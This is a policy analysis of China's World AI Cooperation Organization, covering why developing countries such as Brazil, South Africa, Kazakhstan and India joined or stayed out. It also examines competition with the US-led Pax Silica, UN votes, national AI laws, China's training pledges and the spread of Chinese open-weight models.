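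Defenders of China reply that Western states also spread their norms through institutions. Basu himself says the United States shaped internet governance to reflect democratic values and benefit Western companies. The EU's AI law influences countries that want access to its market. Jiaman Hu argues in The Diplomat that developing countries already live with terms that American platform companies set. On this view, governments that choose Chinese suppliers are working out which dependency they can manage more easily. Hu attributes China's appeal more to gaps in the existing order than to Chinese soft power. Some critics of China recommend the same methods. Carrozza, in *Discourse and Norms along China's Digital Silk Road*, urges liberal democracies to offer training and scholarships in digital governance.

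The reply answers objections to the method, because it is ordinary for a state to train foreign officials in its own way of regulating. The reply does not address Caster's main complaint, which is about the content. International human rights law gives people a standard they can hold their own government to, and the government can invoke cyber sovereignty to reject it. Someone who thinks both campaigns are equally self-interested can still prefer to live under one campaign's rules.

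### A new label for existing work

Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks that treating WAICO mainly as a norm-setting body may be "the wrong starting point". On present evidence, she sees it as a container for AI projects that China already runs with individual countries, and she finds its vagueness typical of China's recent initiatives. The Digital Silk Road is a precedent. According to DFRLab, companies and local governments sometimes put its official brand on existing commercial projects.

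Xi's list of promises gives this reading some support. He said China would "develop" AI centres with six groupings, at least two of which already had one. Basu notes that China set up a centre with the BRICS countries in January 2025, and IDSA dates the ASEAN centre to the same year. Yao reports that a plan for a third, with the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, was public before the speech. "Develop" could mean expanding existing centres. New ones are more likely with the Arab League, the African Union and the Latin American and Caribbean states.

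Bringing existing projects into a new organisation can still change them. Hao expects WAICO to turn separate commercial deals into a more stable network that links technology with training, finance and governance. Its Council and Secretariat also give it a formal structure that the Digital Silk Road never had. Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, takes a middle position in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. She says China's earlier attempts to found technology governance organisations were not particularly successful, but finds this offer more attractive than most because developing countries cannot afford the leading American models. She wants to see a broader range of countries sign before she believes it is gaining traction.

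Blablová still expects norms to spread, but more through infrastructure and models than through documents, as countries that build on cheap Chinese models gradually adopt the governance and safety principles that come with them. If she is right, the text of the WAICO agreement matters less than which models its members use, and countries that never join could be just as exposed to those principles. She also thinks WAICO could encourage better testing, which would be useful because studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to manipulate into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones.

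On this reading, much depends on whether Chinese companies keep giving their models away. Alicia García Herrero, chief economist for Asia Pacific at the bank Natixis, argues in the same CEIAS collection that the strategy wins users but earns very little profit. Companies cannot charge a lasting premium for a model whose weights anyone can run, and fierce competition inside China lowers margins further. The companies the state relies on to achieve its ambitions may then lack the money to keep competing. The state could subsidise them, or they could earn money from cloud services, but the offer to developing countries would then depend on a budget decision in Beijing or on paying customers.

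The supply might also shrink for security reasons. Chatham House cites a *Financial Times* report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their models' weights. Xi endorsed open source in his July speech, which Schaefer reads as a sign that China is not ready to abandon it. If China restricted downloads, people abroad would keep the copies they already have, but those copies would soon fall behind newer models.

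### Where the readings part

**Are states attracted or paid?** The partnership reading holds only if governments value what China stands for, or at least see its proposals as fair. Kazakhstan shows how hard it is to judge a government's motives. On 16 July 2026, the day the WAICO agreement was signed, Kazakhstan and China announced more than 70 documents worth over $15 billion, including a partnership with Huawei. The Times of Central Asia's *Tokayev Offers Astana to Host New Global AI Body's First Meeting* (2026) notes that the total includes memoranda, so much of the money may never arrive. Three weeks earlier Kazakhstan had joined Pax Silica, an American-backed grouping for AI supply chains, and that same month it announced a $10 billion package of AI agreements involving American companies. Kazakhstan may have signed in Shanghai neither for money nor out of conviction, since signing did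 not hurt its relations with either side. Better evidence would come from a government that supports China's position when it has little to gain, or that keeps supporting it after getting a better offer.

Basu and Caster's reading holds only if joining changes a member's rules or votes. Belarus, Cuba and Russia can't settle this because they shared much of China's outlook before they signed. Brazil, Kenya and South Africa are better tests because they already had data protection laws that drew on European models. If their new AI rules or UN positions moved towards China's after they joined, and those of similar non-members did not, the case for norm export would be much stronger.

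China's early ratification was a start, but Xi's promises run until 2031, so it is too early to say whether China will deliver. New centres in Africa and Latin America, with staff and computing power, would count against the view that WAICO is only a label. They would not show whether China seeks partnership or exports its norms, because Caster's norm-export argument also depends on the training taking place. To tell these two apart, one would need to know what the courses teach, since a class on auditing a supplier's model and a class on policing online speech would both count towards the 5,000.

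## How developing countries have responded

By November 2026, 38 governments had signed the WAICO agreement. Few have explained why in detail, so who joined and who stayed out is often better evidence of governments' reasons than what they said.

### Governments' reasons for joining

Governments have published only general explanations for joining the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Ethiopia's technology ministry said that membership reflected its "growing commitment" to AI, digital transformation and international cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). *Uzbekistan Becomes a Founding Member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), from Uzbekistan's Ministry of Justice, also gives international cooperation as the purpose. These statements are weak evidence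 of motive, because a government that joined to please a lender would probably give similar reasons.

Hárs (2026), in *WAICO emerges*, argues that Ethiopia and Kenya "had little choice" but to join WAICO because they owe China so much for infrastructure. Debt may have mattered in both cases, but it does not reliably predict which countries joined. Angola has borrowed more from China than any other African country, yet it was not among the first 37 signatories. South Africa, which depends far less on Chinese loans, was a founder.

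Close ties with China don't predict membership very well either. BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference & High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026) records that Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, spoke at the opening of the Shanghai conference. Thailand did not sign that month, however, and Hárs calls its absence "somewhat of a mystery", given how close the two countries are. Nearly all of Africa's 54 states take part in the Belt and Road, but only 13 had signed by the end of July. Some of the others may just be slow to sign. Still, so many absences suggest that China's partners felt free to decline, which makes the signatures a little more meaningful.

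Bilal Habib Qazi, an analyst at a research institute in Islamabad, writes in Asia Times (2026) that countries used to following other people's AI rules have reason to accept an invitation to help write them, even one that serves China's interests. A government could want a say in the rules without admiring how China governs AI at home.

### Brazil, South Africa and India

Brazil, South Africa and India belong to BRICS, a group of eleven large emerging economies. At least seven BRICS members have signed the WAICO agreement. Egypt, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were not among the first 37 signatories.

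**Brazil** has the most to reconcile between its own AI legislation and China's approach. In December 2024 its Senate passed AI bill 2338/2023 and sent it to the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies. The Senate's text sorts AI systems by risk, much as the EU's AI law does. It would also give people rights against companies and agencies that use AI on them. Someone affected by an automated decision could ask for an explanation, contest the result and, in high-risk cases, have a person review it. The bill gives these rights to individuals, whereas the rights in China's 2023 Initiative belong mainly to states.

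The WAICO agreement does not require Brazil to drop the bill, and Brazil has clear practical interests in joining. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) places the signature within wider talks with China on cloud computing, semiconductors and critical minerals. Esther Dweck, who represented Brazil at the ceremony according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026), is the minister for public management and innovation in public services, so her ministry could use what WAICO offers. Brazil also believed that AI governance should centre on the UN and on development. As host of the BRICS summit in July 2025, it led the group, including China, to a statement calling for this nearly three weeks before China proposed WAICO.

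**South Africa** sent Blade Nzimande, its minister of science, technology and innovation, who met his Chinese counterpart during the trip, BRICS Africa Channel reports. The communications department, under a minister from a different party, has been drafting South Africa's national AI policy, so a training programme agreed with Nzimande's ministry might never reach the officials who write the rules. South Africa also had little to lose in its relations with the United States, which had boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025 and then refused to invite South Africa to its own in 2026.

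**India** stayed out of WAICO and in February 2026 joined Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains. In November, India, the United States and eight other countries signed a declaration that treats protecting those supply chains as a shared task, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

Hárs offers two explanations for India's absence from WAICO. One is that Pakistan, which relied heavily on Chinese weapons in its last armed clash with India, is a member. The other is that India looks to European regulation as a template. Only the first is convincing, since Brazil borrows more from European law than India does and joined anyway, and India's November 2025 AI guidelines rely mostly on existing laws. Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* also points to tensions between India and China,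 and notes that India gave up a seat in discussions with other developing countries.

India hosted a global AI summit in February 2026, and 91 countries and international organisations have endorsed the resulting declaration, according to Eastern Mirror's *The number of countries and international organisations joining the New Delhi Declaration*. The declaration calls for affordable access to AI and for open-source systems, two of China's main themes. Endorsing a declaration is a smaller commitment than joining a treaty organisation, so the 91 endorsements are not directly comparable with the figure of 38 for the Shanghai organisation. But the declaration shows that governments can support the development agenda without working through that organisation.

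American trade policy does not explain why Brazil, India and South Africa chose differently. In August 2025 the United States imposed tariffs of 50% on many goods from both Brazil and India, and 30% on many from South Africa, yet India still chose the American group. Unlike Brazil and South Africa, India has a disputed border with China.

### One country in both groups

Seven countries launched Pax Silica in December 2025, and 25 had signed its declaration by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Of those 25, only Kazakhstan was known to have also joined WAICO, which had 38 signatories. Another American text, the AI Opportunity Statement, had 35 signatories, some of them outside Pax Silica.

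The small overlap makes it look as if countries have already chosen sides, which is partly true in Latin America. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported that Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica and Panama were due to join Pax Silica in June. WAICO's signatories in the region are Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua and Venezuela.

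Pax Silica is looking for countries that can supply minerals, chips, energy or capital, while WAICO is in principle open to all states. Kazakhstan mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and provided 28% of the uranium delivered to American reactor operators, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). Lesotho and Togo have nothing comparable to offer. A poor country may therefore have joined WAICO without having a realistic choice between the two groups.

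The US State Department drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that Pax Silica membership "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. In a Reuters report on the draft, carried by the *Taipei Times* (2026), an American official said "you can't have it both ways". The department had not sent the letter by 9 November, according to *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026), an opinion article in *The Astana Times*.

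Kazakhstan has continued to work with both the U.S. and Chinese AI frameworks. Its government calls its foreign policy "multi-vector", meaning that it keeps useful relations with rival powers. In *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (Haidar, 2026), the political scientist Zamir Karazhanov said Kazakhstan was unlikely to give up AI cooperation with China, though much would depend on how hard Washington pushed. If the letter does go out and Kazakhstan stays in WAICO despite losing American investment, that would be much better evidence of commitment than signing was.

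Kazakhstan also readily joins international organizations. In August 2026 it was one of eight candidates to join the Digital Cooperation Organization (2026), a Riyadh-based body that promotes the digital economy. Kenya and Zambia, which have both signed the WAICO agreement, were also candidates. For such governments, WAICO may be one useful membership among several.

### How much American policy helps China

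The United States has promoted exports of the "American AI stack", a package of chips, cloud services, models and applications, since President Trump signed an executive order to that effect in July 2025. Pax Silica extends the idea to partners. In a joint statement from its June summit, signatories committed to explore exporting such packages together and to widen access to computing power, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026).

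Countries that sign the American AI declaration commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Brazil would find that hard to reconcile with the bill its Senate passed. WAICO asks its members to align their rules but doesn't specify how strict those rules should be. A government that wants to regulate AI firmly may therefore find the Chinese organisation easier to join, even though the democratic power might be expected to offer the more rights-friendly terms.

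American export controls have probably helped China as well. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced chips to most of the world, including Brazil, India, Kenya and South Africa. The Trump administration abandoned it in May, before companies had to comply, but officials in those countries had already seen that their access to American chips could depend on a decision in Washington. The United States also helped China by withdrawing from two digital-policy groups in early 2026.

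These policies cannot be the whole explanation, because developing countries already wanted help with AI. When 142 states, including the United States, sponsored China's UN resolution in mid-2024, the United States was still in both groups, and neither the chip caps nor Pax Silica existed. US actions since then have made China's offer look better by comparison, above all because China does not ask its partners to choose sides. Sorabh Bajaj of FLAME University in India told Outlook Business that WAICO gives developing countries technical help without Western regulatory demands, but warned that those in debt face a severe risk of "algorithmic lock-in", or dependence on a supplier's systems that they cannot easily leave.

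### Public opinion and Chinese aid

Soft power can also influence public opinion. The research network Afrobarometer surveyed people in 34 African countries between 2019 and 2021. On average, 63% called China's economic and political influence positive, and 60% said the same of the United States. Fewer saw China as the best model for their own country's development, with 22% naming China and 33% the United States. The survey predates China's AI diplomacy, so it provides only a baseline.

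Elite opinion does not seem to have decided whether Southeast Asian countries signed the WAICO agreement. The ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore asks professionals in government, business, research and the media which side the region should take if it had to align with either China or the United States. A narrow majority chose China in 2024 (50.5%) and the United States in 2025 (52.3%). In 2024, about three-quarters of respondents in Indonesia and Malaysia chose China, and both countries became founding members of WAICO. But 79% of those in Vietnam chose the United States, and Vietnam also signed the agreement, two weeks after the founders.

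Researchers have also tested whether Chinese aid improves people's opinion of China, with differing results. *Foreign Aid and Soft Power* (Blair, Marty and Roessler 2022) combines Afrobarometer surveys with records of aid projects in 38 African countries. It compares people living near projects that had gone ahead with people living near sites where projects were still planned, which helps separate the effect of aid from differences in the places donors choose. Chinese aid did not raise support for China and may have lowered it, while American aid appeared to raise support for the United States. Chinese aid also did not weaken people's belief in elections, which is evidence against the simple view that aid spreads the donor's political values.

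*Can Aid Buy Foreign Public Support?*, by Wellner and four co-authors, covers 126 countries from 2006 to 2017. It uses Gallup World Poll data on approval of China's leadership and the dates on which China committed to, started and finished each project. It finds that finished projects can increase approval of China, although the effect depends on the countries studied and on whether the analysis covers whole countries or the regions where the projects are located.

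Both studies could be right. People who live beside a building site put up with the noise and may get few of the jobs, while people elsewhere in the country mostly hear about the new road. Neither study covers AI. Citizens can read a donor's name on a hospital sign, but few will ever know which company's model sorts their tax returns or who trained the official responsible for it. If donors get credit because their aid is visible, AI aid could earn them less credit from the public and more from the officials who receive the training.

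### Votes at the UN

Few recorded votes show how developing countries have responded. The General Assembly adopted its March and July 2024 resolutions on civilian AI without a vote, and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, produces a co-chairs' summary and takes no votes. The most useful recorded votes predate WAICO.

In November 2023, 164 states voted for a draft resolution on autonomous weapons in a General Assembly committee, while China abstained. Of the 36 other countries known to have signed the WAICO agreement by the end of July 2026, only Iran also abstained, and Belarus and Russia voted against. WAICO covers only civilian AI, so the vote is weak evidence of how its members would vote on that subject, but it shows that they were not a Chinese bloc before they signed.

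In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. It is hard to tell from such a wide margin which countries follow China. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. China voted in favour, but so did many American allies, so a vote with the majority is not a sign of Chinese influence.

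The chair's statement from the Shanghai conference, reproduced by BRICS Africa Channel, proposes that states consider international trade rules for AI, with fair access to competition for companies from every country. Such rules could make it harder to exclude Chinese suppliers. If China takes the idea to the UN and the United States opposes it, the votes of Brazil, Kenya and Indonesia would be a better test of developing countries' positions than any resolution so far.

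### National AI laws

The new laws do not show much Chinese influence either, though it has had little time to take effect. Kazakhstan adopted its AI law in November 2025 and Vietnam passed one in December, months before either country signed the WAICO agreement. Vietnam's law sorts AI systems by risk, an approach most people associate with the EU. Kazakhstan's law makes the owners of AI systems responsible for labelling synthetic content. China has required such labels since September 2025, but the EU's AI law also contains a labelling duty, so it is impossible to tell from that clause alone where Kazakhstan got the idea.

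Some Chinese rules are more distinctive. China requires companies to register certain algorithms with the state and to pass a security assessment before they offer the public a chatbot that could sway opinion. It also requires generated content to reflect "core socialist values". If several WAICO members adopted close equivalents after their officials had trained in China, the similarity would probably not be a coincidence.

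Chinese scholars seem to recognise that Europe has a head start in setting rules. *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective* (Jiang, 2026), a Fudan University report, describes how the pull of the European market leads companies to apply EU rules worldwide, and says that BRICS governments often have to weigh such outside requirements when they write their own. It lists divergent legislation and different views of digital sovereignty among the obstacles to cooperation. All eleven BRICS members had published a national AI strategy by 2024, so none was relying on WAICO to set its priorities.

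### What China has delivered

In July 2026, Xi promised 5,000 AI training places over five years. That is 1,000 a year, or about seven for each of the 134 members of the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN. Training seven well-chosen regulators could make a real difference in a small ministry, but it would not be enough to staff a national AI programme.

China's AI training pledge is also small by its own standards. In September 2024 China promised African countries 60,000 training places over three years, across all subjects. That is 20,000 a year for one continent, twenty times the yearly AI pledge for the whole developing world. China could meet the AI target by adding an AI module to a fraction of the courses it already runs, so meeting it would not necessarily mean China had provided anything new.

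By early December 2026 the pledge was less than five months old. At an even pace, China would have filled about 390 places by then. Legal progress is the easiest to verify, as China has ratified the agreement and Russia has accepted it. China says that WAICO will concentrate on practical partnerships and capacity-building as it prepares to start work, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Qazi, who is sympathetic to the project, thinks governments should see results before giving China credit for closing the gap in access. He notes that China also gave few details when it first proposed the organisation in 2025.

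The weather-warning system MAZU may be the easiest part of Xi's pledge to deliver, because China's meteorological agency had already presented it at the 2025 Shanghai conference, a year before the pledge. Whether it saves lives will depend on local weather data and on officials who can get a warning to a village in time. The promised regional AI centres are harder to judge, since China could "develop" one by building a large new computing cluster or by opening only an office.

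### Who uses Chinese models

Chinese AI has spread faster than Chinese diplomacy. In January 2026 Microsoft's AI Economy Institute published estimates of DeepSeek's share of AI use in each country. DeepSeek is the Chinese company whose free chatbot and open-weight models became famous a year earlier. Its share was 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. DeepSeek use was two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek, and its estimates may miss people who run downloaded models on their own machines, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

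OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in any of those three countries, which is a simpler explanation for the numbers than Chinese influence, though all three have signed the WAICO agreement. In much of Africa, price is probably decisive, because a free chatbot reaches people who cannot afford a monthly subscription.

Governments and public institutions pick models for practical reasons too. Singapore helped found Pax Silica and has not joined WAICO, yet in November 2025 its national AI programme released a version of its Sea-Lion models for Southeast Asian languages that was built on Alibaba's Qwen. Kazakhstan launched its national language model with the Chinese company 01.AI and bought OpenAI licences for its teachers.

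Saif Khan, a former technology adviser at the US Commerce Department, expects much of the world to lean towards Chinese open-weight models, "at least on the margin". In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), he links this to growing calls for "AI sovereignty", by which governments mean control over the AI they depend on. A ministry can keep a downloaded model on its own servers, where no foreign company can switch it off. The same wish for independence could equally make governments wary of Chinese data centres or of standards written in Shanghai.
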